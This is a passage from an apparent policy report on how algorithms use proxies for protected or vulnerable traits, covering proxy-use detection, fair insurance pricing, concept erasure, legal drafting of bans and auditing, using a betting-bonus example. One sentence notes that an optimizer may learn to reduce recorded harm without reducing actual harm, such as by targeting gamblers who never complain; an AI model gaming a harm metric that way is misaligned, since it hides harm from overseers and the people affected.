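The site may use the fact that someone deposits at 3 a.m. if they do so because they work night shifts, but not if they do so because they are distressed. A regulator could also block only some of the causal paths from a trait to a decision, for example by letting an insurer charge smokers more even if sex influences who smokes. The company needs a causal model, and data alone rarely settle which one is right. Boonen and colleagues give this as one reason insurers have made little use of the approach.

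### Proxy use inside a model

A company can satisfy independence and still rely on the trait. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a retailer that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. To hide this, it also sends the advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant but ignore its advertising. Pregnant and non-pregnant customers then get the advertisements at the same rate, yet the retailer still infers pregnancy and acts on it. The betting site could do the same by sending bonuses to people who never open its emails.

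Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use by the steps inside a model. They split the model into an intermediate calculation, u, and the remaining steps, which turn u and the other data into an output. They then measure two things:

association = 1 − [H(u | s) + H(s | u)] / H(u, s)

influence = P(the output changes when another random person's u replaces this person's)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 0 if u and s are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It measures prediction in both directions so that a whole purchase history doesn't count as a proxy for pregnancy merely because someone could predict pregnancy from it. A model has "(ε, δ)-proxy use" if some u has an association with s of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

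Suppose the betting site sends a bonus to everyone who deposits after 2 a.m. The check on the hour has an association of about 0.18 with distress and an influence of about 0.17. Both exceed 0.1, the level of a proxy that Datta and colleagues removed in one test. The rule would pass if the thresholds were 0.2, even though a user in distress is 15 times as likely as anyone else to get the bonus. Thresholds therefore need particular care when a trait is rare.

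The researchers' software searches a model for proxy use and reports each case as a "witness", which identifies the calculation responsible. A person then judges whether the use is appropriate. In a model that predicted which students' grades would suffer, study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but the researchers accepted its use because studying clearly affects grades. If the person decides a use is inappropriate, the software replaces the calculation, or a part of the model close to it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces the model's performance least.

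In one test, researchers used census data on about 48,000 adults to train a model to predict income without using marital status. The model relied instead on relationship status, which is almost the same thing. When they removed relationship status too and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and capital losses into a new proxy. The repair removed the new proxy and left most of the model unchanged.

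The method requires access to the model's workings, data on the trait and a company that isn't trying to evade the search. The software handles decision trees, linear models and similar programs, but not the neural networks behind chatbots. It can also miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. Looking inside the model has a theoretical justification, though, because Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. One is that replacing a trait with a perfect predictor of it still counts as using the trait. Another is that a model whose inputs are unrelated to a trait doesn't count as using it.

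### Averaging out the trait

Insurance researchers have a simpler method for predictions. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, start from the most accurate price, E[Y | x, s], which uses the trait openly. If the insurer deletes the trait, it gets the weighted average described in the previous section, whose weights, P(s | x), depend on what x reveals about the customer. The "discrimination-free" premium replaces them with P(s), the share of all customers who have each value of the trait:

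h(x) = Σₛ E[Y | x, s] × P(s)

Every customer now gets the same weights, so x no longer serves as a clue to s. For the young drivers in the insurance section, the formula gives a premium of 800 pounds in every occupation, which removes the 240-pound gap between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

The discrimination-free premium keeps the differences that x itself explains. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, smoking adds 100 to a customer's expected claims, and being a woman adds 320 between the ages of 20 and 40. About 80% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. If the insurer simply deletes gender from the model, a 30-year-old smoker pays 260 more than a non-smoker of the same age: 100 for smoking and 160 for being more likely to be a woman. Under the discrimination-free premium, the smoker pays only 100 more.

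This premium doesn't satisfy independence. In the simulation, 53% of women and 11% of men smoke, so women still pay more on average. Whether that is fair depends on whether smoking is a legitimate factor, which the formula can't determine.

The insurer doesn't need to ask new customers for the trait, but it needs trait data to estimate E[Y | x, s]. Lindholm and colleagues reduce the amount of trait data needed with a neural network that calculates a price for each value of the trait and predicts the trait where it is missing. They could train it with trait data for only some customers, although they tested it on synthetic data.

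Zhang and colleagues instead have a trusted third party hold deliberately unreliable labels. For a trait with two values, each label might be correct with a probability of 0.9. Nobody can then be sure of any individual's trait, but the third party can correct for the known error rate across the whole data set. Accuracy fell slightly when they reduced the probability to 0.8 and more sharply at 0.7, and at 0.5 the labels would carry no information about the trait.

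### Removing the trait from embeddings

Many systems turn a person's data into an embedding, a list of numbers that later parts of the software use to make predictions. If the embedding contained no information about a trait, anything calculated from it alone would be independent of the trait, and no one would have to adjust each decision.

One way to attempt this is adversarial training. Engineers train two models together. The main model produces the embedding and does the intended task, while the second, the adversary, tries to guess the trait from the embedding. The main model learns to minimize

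error on the task − λ × the adversary's error

so it benefits when the adversary guesses wrong. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the trait. The weakness is that fooling one adversary doesn't guarantee that a different one would fail, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that the results are often incomplete and the training can be unstable.

Linear concept erasure edits an embedding after training. The best-known version, LEACE, changes an embedding e to

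e′ = e − C^½ P C^(−½) (e − μ)

where μ is the average embedding, C describes how its numbers vary together, and P picks out the direction that separates people with the trait from people without it. LEACE rescales the embedding so that all directions vary equally, isolates that one direction, reverses the rescaling and subtracts the result. The two groups then have the same average embedding, and no linear formula can predict the trait better than a constant guess, at least on the data to which the engineers fitted the method.

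Nonlinear models can still recover an erased trait. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs, then trained new models to recover the erased attributes. On the same score as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recovery, linear models scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. An auditor who tried only linear models could easily conclude that the attributes were gone.

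Their study of chest X-rays also shows that two of the definitions can conflict. A hospital might share embeddings so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but want to hide which patients have had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so a useful linear detector for collapsed lungs will tend to give higher scores to patients with tubes. LEACE forces the average scores of patients with and without tubes to be equal. It reduced a linear detector's performance score for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still recognize tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with a performance score of 0.77.

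He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear models. If the trait and the task are associated, no method can equalize the averages both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the diagnosis. Their alternative equalizes the averages only within each diagnosis, which in effect treats the diagnosis as a legitimate factor. With this method, the detector's score was 0.87 and the attacker's remained at 0.77.

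Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, come closer to full removal. They first tested older methods, including adversarial training, on embeddings of social media posts and short biographies. With embeddings from a language model tuned for the task, even the best older method left race or gender predictable with an accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above guessing. Their own method gradually reduces a measure of statistical dependence that includes nonlinear patterns, and the strongest attacker they tried against it did little better than guessing. Accuracy on the intended task, such as identifying a person's profession, also fell, but it fell less with a more capable language model. Some of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from how a model organizes information.

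### Unlearning traits in recommendation systems

Recommendation systems create an embedding for each user from what that user has watched, bought or rated. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that these embeddings can encode gender, race and age even if none of them appears in the training data. In that case, retraining from scratch doesn't help, because there is no column to leave out. "Attribute unlearning" instead means removing the trait from the embeddings, either by adversarial training or by editing them after training.

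Removing traits one at a time can bring back a trait removed earlier. Yu and colleagues therefore make a separate copy of the embeddings for each trait and edit it to carry less information about that trait while staying close to the original. They then combine the copies with weights chosen to hide all the traits at once. If a regulator adds a trait to the list, the company can edit one new copy and recalculate the weights. *RAID* (2025) reports that another method gave the best protection of those it compared when attackers targeted both age and gender, with only a marginal loss in recommendation quality.

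These tests measure how well an outsider with access to the embeddings can guess a trait. The recommendations can also reveal it. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026), models that saw film recommendations correctly guessed users' gender up to 76% of the time, their age group (one of seven) 47% of the time and their occupation (one of 21) 21% of the time. The gender result is less impressive because about 72% of the people in the full data set are men.

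Hiding a trait from outsiders also doesn't necessarily protect the person who has it. Researchers usually consider unlearning a success if recommendations stay almost as engaging afterward. If a feed holds depressed users' attention with hopeless content, that result would mean most of the harm remained.

### The betting site sends everyone a bonus

Suppose the betting site uses the averaging method for uplift. In this example, a user's other data don't affect uplift once the site knows whether the user is in distress, so every user's expected uplift becomes

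0.1 × £40 + 0.9 × £2 = £5.80

This is more than the 5-pound cost, so the site sends the bonus to all 1,000 users, including all 100 in distress. The site again treats users in distress the same as everyone else, but it now exploits more of them. The bonuses lead users in distress to spend an extra 4,000 pounds in total, compared with 2,400 when the site had only deleted the distress column.

The other strict methods lead to the same result. Independence allows any bonus rate that is the same for both groups, and the most profitable rate is 100%. Perfect erasure would leave the site unable to distinguish its users, because only distress affects uplift in this example. Datta and colleagues' repair would replace the check on the hour with a constant. If the site judged performance by profit, it would choose "always send", which earns 800 pounds, over "never send", which earns nothing.

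These methods were a response to complaints about unequal treatment. If a lender rejects a woman because of her sex, she can point to a man with the same file who got the loan, and the lender can fix this by approving both. A gambler's complaint about the bonus doesn't depend on who else received it. Sending it to 900 other people makes the treatment equal, but the gambler still gets an offer that is hard to resist.

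Averaging works better when the vulnerable group is small. If only 50 of the 1,000 users were in distress, the average uplift would be 3.90 pounds and the site would send no bonuses. It would send them to everyone once about 8% of users were in distress, so averaging is most likely to fail for products that attract many vulnerable people. It also fails when an action costs almost nothing, such as sending a notification or showing another video, because even a tiny average uplift justifies it.

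### Counting harm or limiting offers

An alternative is to leave the inputs alone and change what the system maximizes. The site would

choose the a that maximizes E[Y(a) | x] − c(a) − λ × E[H(a) | x]

where H(a) is the harm the action does, in pounds, and λ is how heavily the site must count it. Suppose a bonus does 50 pounds' worth of harm to a user in distress, for example through debt, and none to anyone else. With λ set to 1, the site's score is 15 pounds worse for each bonus to a user in distress and 3 pounds worse for each bonus to anyone else. It sends none.

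A proxy no longer helps the site if the rule sets the harm at more than 35 pounds, because then no group of users is worth a bonus, whatever mix of people it contains. If the rule set the harm at only 20 pounds, the site would still target users it knew to be in distress.

With this objective, knowing the trait can even protect people. Suppose the bonus cost 1 pound instead of 5, and the harm was still 50 pounds. The bonus would then be worth sending to ordinary users too.

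| What the site knows | Users in distress who get the bonus | Other users who get it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in distress | 0 | 900 |
| Only the hour of deposit | 40 | 864 |
| Nothing about the user | 0 | 0 |

In this case, banning the use of distress would make things worse if the site still had access to the hour of deposit, because it would then send bonuses to 40 people who would not otherwise have received them.

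Harm is hard to measure. A betting site could count requests to be blocked, complaints and deposits above limits users had set for themselves, but some harm appears months later, and some the company never learns about. Someone also has to choose λ, and a company would have a reason to set its own low. An optimizer may also learn to reduce recorded harm without reducing actual harm, for example by targeting gamblers who never complain. Filtering the training data had a similar effect on the booking assistant in the chatbot experiment.

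The site could also change how it measures the response, for instance by counting only spending from bonuses that users confirm the next day. In the imagined test of this delay, the uplift among users in distress was still 10 pounds, so the site would make less from them but keep targeting them.

Capping the action is cruder but much easier to check, because a regulator can count messages without knowing which gamblers are in distress. A limit of one bonus a month instead of one a week would cut a distressed gambler's extra spending from 2,080 pounds a year to 480. The price cap in Dubé and Misra's ZipRecruiter simulation also suggests that caps can have a large effect. But a cap on frequency doesn't change who gets the offers, so the betting site would still send its monthly bonus to the same 100 people.

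A more selective limit would bar bonuses to anyone probably in distress. If the site excluded its night-time depositors, the average uplift among the remaining users would be too small to justify a 5-pound bonus, and nobody would get one. This limit works only if the law lets the site estimate who is in distress.

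## How should the text of a ban be written?

The wording of a ban determines whether a betting site may estimate which users are in distress in order to protect them. It also determines whether the site may keep using the hour at which a user deposits money, and whether it can escape liability by never checking what that hour indicates.

### Lists of traits, proxies and permitted inputs

Most bans name traits, as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act does when it forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed traits. An engineer can tell from such a list which columns to remove from the data. But the list omits any trait that legislators didn't think of, and the phrase "on the basis of" doesn't settle whether the ban covers data that stands in for a listed trait, or decisions that affect groups unequally without using one.

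The effects test that the CFPB removed in 2026 rested on a sentence that regulators added to Regulation B in 1977, according to NCLC. Legislators who want a ban to cover substitutes or effects would be wise to put that in the statute, where an agency can't delete it.

A ban can also name a proxy. Regulation B forbids a lender to consider "whether there is a telephone listing in the name of an applicant". Such a rule is easy to check but can become outdated, since few applicants now have a listed telephone. It is also narrow. If a law named only the hour of deposit as a proxy for gambling distress, a betting site could infer distress from repeat deposits after losses instead.

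California's car insurance law instead names what insurers may use. Under it, "the use of any criterion without approval shall constitute unfair discrimination". This bars even undiscovered proxies, but someone has to approve each input. The method suits a premium that depends on a dozen factors, but would be much harder to apply to a video feed that uses thousands of features, many of them unnamed. For a betting bonus, which is closer to the premium, a regulator could let sites consider only whether a customer is new and whether they have asked for offers. Ordinary customers would lose little of value.

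### Clauses about inference, intent, knowledge and effect

New Jersey's grocery pricing law covers personal data "including data derived, or inferred from other data", as the Future of Privacy Forum quotes it. Those words stop a shop from arguing that an estimate of someone's income isn't data about them. They work well because the law restricts all personal data. If a law barred only inferred traits, a betting site could say it only predicted spending and never inferred distress.

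The intent test in Regulation B covers neutral criteria that lenders "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. It applies to a manager who deliberately picks a proxy for the trait, but not to a model that finds one by itself. Because the test includes "advantaging," a lender that deliberately used a proxy to help a disadvantaged group would also fail it.

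A knowledge threshold makes liability depend on what the company knew. The EU's Digital Services Act bans advertising to minors based on profiling when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. This protects companies that make an honest mistake about a user's age, but also those that avoid finding it out.

Maryland's pricing law contains an effects test, so nobody has to prove intent. A food store may not use protected class data if doing so "has the effect of withholding or denying" an advantage that others receive. However, the drafters were thinking of people who get less than others, and the betting site's gamblers get more. The wording could even prevent a store from using health data to protect a customer with diabetes, because ending that customer's sweets coupons would withhold an advantage.

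For each method a legislature might use to protect people in gambling distress, the table shows which kinds of data the site could still use to choose who gets a bonus.

| Drafting method | Record of distress | Estimated distress score | Hour of deposit | Repeat deposits after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of named traits | Banned | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| List naming the hour of deposit as a proxy | Allowed | Allowed if built from other data | Banned | Allowed |
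| List of permitted inputs | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Bar on inferred data | Allowed | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intent test | Banned if someone meant to target distress | Same | Same | Same |
| Knowledge threshold | Banned | Probably banned | Allowed until the site learns what it indicates | Same |
| Effects test | Banned unless justified | Same | Same | Same |

None of these methods stops the site from sending the bonus to all 1,000 users. A legislature that objects to that needs to limit the offer itself.

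### When EU law treats an inference as sensitive

The "unclear" entries in the table depend on what counts as data about a trait. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice of the EU has broadly interpreted what counts as data in these categories.

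In the Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, such as a spouse's name. It reasoned that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of giving such traits extra protection.

In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, July 2023), the Court applied this to tracking. Meta collected data about what Facebook users did on other companies' websites and apps, and linked it to their accounts. Some of those sites, such as dating sites for gay people, concerned sensitive subjects. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data reveal sensitive information about a person, even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to learn it. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban applies to the whole set.

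*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), from October 2024, dealt with uncertainty about whom the data describes. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon's marketplace. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, thought the orders weren't health data, since people often buy medicine for someone else. The Court disagreed, holding that an order is health data if the customer is probably the person who will take the medicine.

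Together, these rulings weaken the betting site's defense that its model only estimates spending. Gambling disorder is a health condition, the site's aim is irrelevant, and an inference needn't be certain. Of the 96 users who deposit after 2 a.m., 60 are in distress. The site could still argue its case, because a late deposit is a more distant clue to illness than an order for medicine. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership summarizes the case law as covering traits that a company can infer "with a sufficient degree of likelihood", but the Court has never put a number on that likelihood. Among the site's other users, the chance of distress is about 4%. If a 4% chance were enough, almost every record of human behavior would be health data, and companies would need consent or another exception to process any of it.

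The rulings also do nothing for traits outside Article 9, such as being unable to pay the rent, however certain the inference.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission nearly proposed to reverse these rulings in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws published in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the GDPR would then have covered little beyond explicit statements like "I am Muslim", and would no longer have protected patterns such as visits to a health clinic. The ban would have lost most of its force against behavior-optimizing systems, which rarely work from explicit statements.

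The Commission dropped the change, which Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus* calls the most controversial proposal in the leaked version. Brandstätter (2025), in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, confirmed on the day of publication that the definition would stay the same.

But the official proposal adds an exception for AI. According to a document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the exception applies when a company developing or operating AI doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the system anyway, and the company would have to put safeguards in place. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) objects that sensitive data could stay in an AI system whenever removing it would be disproportionate, which would weaken protection for both stated and inferred traits.

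The exception would make the company's aim legally relevant again, after *Meta Platforms* had made it irrelevant. A betting site could say that it never set out to process health data and that traces of addiction merely remained in its deposit records. The Commission's text partly addresses this by requiring a company that can't remove the data to keep them from being used to produce outputs, such as a decision to send a bonus. The exception would give the site little help if courts applied that requirement to traits spread across thousands of ordinary records. But if they applied it only to sensitive data that the company had identified, the site would have a reason not to identify any.

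None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that this position would allow sensitive data to be used in biometric verification and AI training, with new safeguards. The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two institutions must then negotiate, and the three rulings stand until they finish.

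### When is a proxy as good as the trait?

Discrimination law needs its own way to decide whether using a proxy is direct or indirect discrimination, because the answer affects whether a company can defend the practice. In the EU, direct discrimination (roughly, disparate treatment) is usually unlawful whatever the reason for it. A company can defend indirect discrimination (roughly, disparate impact) by showing that its rule is a justified way to pursue a legitimate aim.

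*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two conditions, proxy capacity and proxy use, for treating an algorithm's use of a proxy as direct discrimination. A feature has proxy capacity if it is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. Proxy use means the algorithm relies on the feature when it treats people differently. The conditions resemble the association and influence that Datta and colleagues measure inside a model, but proxy capacity is a legal question as well as a statistical one.

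Older cases show how close the link has to be. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay when his wife of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. The link can therefore be exact in only one direction, as everyone refused a job under such a rule is a woman, although most women aren't pregnant at any given time.

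The hour of deposit fails this standard in both directions, because 36 of the 96 night-time depositors aren't in distress and 40 of the 100 people in distress deposit earlier. So even if discrimination law protected gambling distress, the site could try to justify using the hour. Allowing a justification seems right for weak proxies, since a ban without any defense would prohibit much ordinary data. It is less satisfactory for a model that combines many weak proxies into a very accurate one. If the model flagged 97 people, 95 of them in distress, a court would have to decide whether the link was still inextricable despite the two exceptions.

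*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses formal logic to define a proxy. A feature is a proxy for a trait if, in some context, learning the feature's value lets you deduce the trait when you otherwise couldn't. The paper's example comes from a German credit data set that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. You can generally infer little about an applicant's sex from the fact that they are single, but in this data set a single applicant who wants a car loan must be a man. A model approved one such applicant, and the reasons it relied on, including being single and wanting a car, could only have applied to men.

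The definition requires certainty, so it misses the hour of deposit, just as the legal test does. It also depends on the data, because plenty of single women do borrow for cars. It is useful for drafting because Sonna and Grastien prove from it that wherever a proxy exists, someone can write two models that make the same decision about every real person, although only one uses the forbidden trait. A clause that bars only the trait itself would prohibit one model and allow the other. This is a good reason to include words like "alone or in combination", as Maryland's law does in defining protected class data.

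### Must a company know the trait to protect the person?

The main objection to forbidding a trait is that companies may need data about it to help people. British law, for example, requires online gambling operators to look for signs of harm by monitoring indicators such as how much a customer spends, how that spending changes, how long the customer plays and whether they use tools like deposit limits. Since February 2025, operators must also check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits exceed 150 pounds in 30 days. A blanket ban on processing data about addiction or debt would make these checks illegal.

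In the Sky Betting case, *RTM v Bonne Terre*, the Court of Appeal made the test for consent objective. It also rejected a middle position that Sky Betting and the UK's data protection regulator had proposed, in which a customer's vulnerability would have counted against consent if the company knew or should have known of it.

Lord Justice Warby suggested another route in a remark that was not part of the binding decision. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) quotes him as saying that processing might not be fair if the company "knew or should have known" that something had compromised the person's ability to choose. A gambling regulator's code of practice might also be relevant. If courts adopted this view, a company could be forbidden to use signs of addiction to send a customer marketing, even if the customer had agreed to receive it. The words "should have known"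 would matter most, because a British operator that must monitor its customers can hardly argue that it had no way of noticing.

The law on consent may change again. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that on 28 September the court gave the claimant permission to appeal in part. The issues he raised include whether consent has a subjective element and two procedural questions. If he won on consent, an addicted customer's agreement could be invalid even if the company did not know about the addiction. This rule would protect more people than a fairness rule, but no company could be sure of complying with it, which was one of the Court of Appeal's main reasons for rejecting it.

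Protecting minors presents the same difficulty, but without the medical evidence. A platform can't switch off profiling for children unless it has some idea which users are children. Estimates of age from faces are imprecise near the cutoff age. In a 2024 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that even the most accurate program had an average error of about three years on visa photographs. With errors of that size, many 16-year-olds will pass for 19.

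The level of certainty about a user's age that a law requires should depend on the harm a mistake would do. An adult mistaken for a minor loses little by seeing advertisements that don't use a profile, while a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult loses the protection altogether. This difference favors California's approach to feeds, which treats users of uncertain age as minors, over the Digital Services Act's requirement of reasonable certainty that a user is a minor.

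Collecting data to protect people is also risky, because the company may use the data for something else. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle US government claims that it had used phone numbers and email addresses to target advertisements after telling users it wanted them for account security. New York's law on addictive feeds tries to prevent this by requiring companies to use information collected for checking age only for that purpose and to delete it immediately afterward.

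### Traders who need not collect more data

The proposed Digital Fairness Act is more cautious. Its articles on profiled advertising and pricing do not require traders to process additional data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that these articles leave age checks to a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act.

That exemption largely answers the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's warning about more invasive profiling. The Centre also worried that firms might avoid privacy-enhancing technologies, which let them analyze data without seeing individual records, because these would make it harder to check for vulnerable customers. A company with no duty to check wouldn't have that reason to avoid them.

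But combined with the requirement of reasonable certainty, the exemption lets a trader benefit from ignorance. A better version would distinguish between collecting new data and examining data the trader already uses. The betting site can compare two lists it already has to discover that its bonuses go mostly to people who later ask it to block them, without asking anyone about their health. A law could excuse the site from gathering more information but still hold it responsible for what it would have learned from those lists.

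### Using a trait only to reduce pressure

The simplest reply to the objection about protection is that a law can let a company use a trait to reduce the pressure on a person and forbid it to use the same trait to increase the pressure. The rules on older borrowers and renewing insurance customers already work this way, and so does the instruction to British gambling operators to stop bonuses for people who show strong signs of harm. The reply is partly convincing, because a company can use the same list of customers in distress for either purpose.

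A ban that stops a site from using distress to increase anyone's bonus, but lets it use distress to reduce bonuses, leaves a loophole. The site could first plan a bonus for all 1,000 users, which requires no personal data, and then cancel the bonuses of the 900 people who aren't on its distress list. Nobody's bonus would have increased because of distress, and 900 people would be under less pressure. But the site would now be sending bonuses only to the 100 people the rule was supposed to protect, which would raise its gain from 800 to 3,500 pounds.

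To prevent this, the rule should compare people rather than stages of a plan. If x stands for everything else the site holds about a user, the condition is

offers(x, in distress) ≤ offers(x, not in distress)

The trick now fails, because a user in distress gets a bonus that an otherwise identical user doesn't. However, a site could still satisfy the condition by ignoring its distress list and awarding bonuses by the hour of deposit, since the two users would have deposited at the same hour. The rule therefore also has to cover substitutes for the forbidden trait.

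The ban must also define pressure. Offering someone fewer betting bonuses clearly reduces pressure, but a loan offer can relieve a debt or deepen it. The conditions for using a trait to help people must not be so demanding that nobody tries to meet them. Under the 2026 version of Regulation B, a for-profit lender that bases a special credit program on a trait it may still use, such as age, must show that each participant would otherwise have been refused credit because of that trait. The regulation still permits these programs, but the National Consumer Law Center expects them to disappear in practice.

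### A sample clause on financial distress

A clause that combines the more useful wording above might read: "'Financial distress' means being unable to pay essential bills or debts on time, or being likely to become unable to do so within three months."

1. A trader must not use a person's financial distress to choose, time, price or word an offer that is likely to increase what the person spends or borrows.
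2. A trader uses financial distress if it uses a record or estimate of it. A trader also uses it by relying on other data, alone or in combination, that predict the person's response mainly because they indicate financial distress. The trader's intention is irrelevant.
3. A trader may use financial distress to withhold an offer, reduce a charge or provide help, as long as the person pays no more in total than a similar customer who is not in distress.
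4. A trader must not use data obtained for paragraph 3 for any other purpose.
5. A trader is liable under paragraph 1 if it knew that it was using financial distress, or could have found out from data it already held. It need not collect more data to find out.

Three cases show where this wording works and where it needs revision.

A borrower owes 3,000 pounds at 2% interest a month, repayable over a year, and has started to miss payments. If the lender notices and freezes the interest, paragraph 3 allows it. If the lender instead spreads the debt over three years at the same rate, the monthly payment falls from about 284 pounds to 118, but the total interest rises from about 404 pounds to 1,237. Paragraph 3 forbids this hardship plan because the borrower pays more than a similar customer who isn't in distress.

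That is too strict for someone who can't pay 284 pounds a month and would otherwise default. Paragraph 3 should compare the plan with what this borrower would probably owe without it, including default charges. This would give the lender more room to help but also to sell expensive extensions as help, so the lender should have to keep a record of the comparison.

Paragraph 1 forbids targeting a payday-loan advertisement at people whose accounts are often overdrawn, whether the lender or the platform's software chooses the audience, provided that the law treats both as traders. The drafters should state explicitly that both are traders, since advertisers often leave the choice of audience to the platform.

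The clause also stops cheaper lenders from reaching the same people. Under Britain's price caps, borrowing 200 pounds for 30 days can cost up to 48 pounds from a payday lender and about 6 pounds from a credit union. A credit union that targeted overdrawn customers would break paragraph 1 too, unless its loan replaced a more expensive one and so reduced a charge. Legislators could exempt loans below a certain price, but they would then be regulating the product as well as the input.

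The payday lender might also buy space beside an article about avoiding eviction. It would need no profile, because the choice of article suggests that the reader is short of money. Paragraph 2 probably covers this, since "other data" could include the page someone is reading. EU advertising law generally does not restrict such contextual advertisements. A legislature that wanted to do the same would have to limit the clause to data from a person's past behavior, and accept that people looking for help with rent will see ads for payday loans.

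An online shop offers a "buy now, pay later" plan to visitors its model predicts will accept. The model uses browsing time because 6% of people who browse after midnight accept, compared with 3% of people who browse during the day. No one at the shop has thought about why late-night browsers accept more often. An intent test would therefore allow the model, and so would a list of banned traits that omitted browsing time.

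Under paragraph 2, the answer depends on where the difference comes from. Suppose that half of the night-time visitors are in financial distress, compared with one in eight of the daytime visitors, and that they accept at these rates:

| | In financial distress | Not in financial distress | All visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After midnight | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| During the day | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The hour makes no difference within either group. It helps the model only by indicating who is in distress, so the shop breaks paragraph 1. If the rates had been 6% at night and 3% by day in both groups, the hour would have had its own effect, and the clause would allow the shop to use it. That effect might come from tiredness, which can weaken judgment as much as money worries can, but a clause about financial distress doesn't cover tiredness.

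Most real cases would fall in between. If people in distress accepted 10% of the time at night and 9% by day, and others 2% and 1%, the overall rates would be 6% and 2%. One point of that four-point gap would come from the hour and three from distress being more common at night. "Mainly" presumably covers three-quarters, but a regulator should set a figure, since companies will otherwise choose their own.

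The clause also conflicts with itself in this case. The shop can make the comparison only if it knows, for at least a sample of visitors, who is in financial distress. Paragraph 5 excuses it from collecting that information, so a shop that holds none could use late-night browsing indefinitely without being liable. Having a regulator run the test on a sample of volunteers and tell the shop the result would be better than making every shop ask customers about their debts. The shop could then no longer claim that it didn't know.

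## How can an auditor detect a forbidden trait in use?

Suppose the law bars the betting site from using gambling distress, and the site says it deleted its distress column years ago. An auditor, who might work for a regulator, a university or a firm the site has hired, can test that claim in several ways. The available tests depend mostly on what the site lets the auditor see.

Specialists describe an auditor's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about what grey-box means. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other visible behavior, and grey-box access means having the logs, prompts and other records of the system in use. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses "gray-box" for seeing a model's scores as well as its decisions. A law that gives auditors grey-box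 access should therefore list the records they can see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders who examine the most advanced AI models often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees.

### Testing from outside

An auditor with no inside access can open pairs of matched accounts. At the betting site, the two accounts in each pair would have the same age, stakes and favorite games, but one would deposit at 3 a.m. and the other at 3 p.m. If the auditor randomly chooses which account in each pair deposits at night, and the night-time accounts get clearly more bonuses, the hour of deposit caused the difference.

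Finding a difference would be good evidence that the site uses the hour, but not that it uses distress, because the result would be the same if the site's operator only wanted more customers during a quiet part of the night. Finding no difference would be even weaker evidence, because the model may need months of betting history before it reacts, or may rely on a sign that the auditor didn't vary.

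A more direct test changes only the trait itself. This works well when the trait is an explicit input, such as a stated age, but badly when other features carry the trait. Sonna and Grastien show this with their two models, which make the same decision about every real person. Flipping the applicant's sex changes the decision of only one model, because the flipped record describes someone who doesn't exist in the data, such as a single woman borrowing for a car. An auditor who relied on this test would fail that model and pass the other.

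An auditor can test a chatbot with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail about the user. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes experiments with identities such as "teenager" and "senior citizen". The stated identity changed the model's answers, although its internal signals separated true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity (86% to 87% of the time). The identity therefore affected what the model expressed, while its underlying knowledge stayed much the same.

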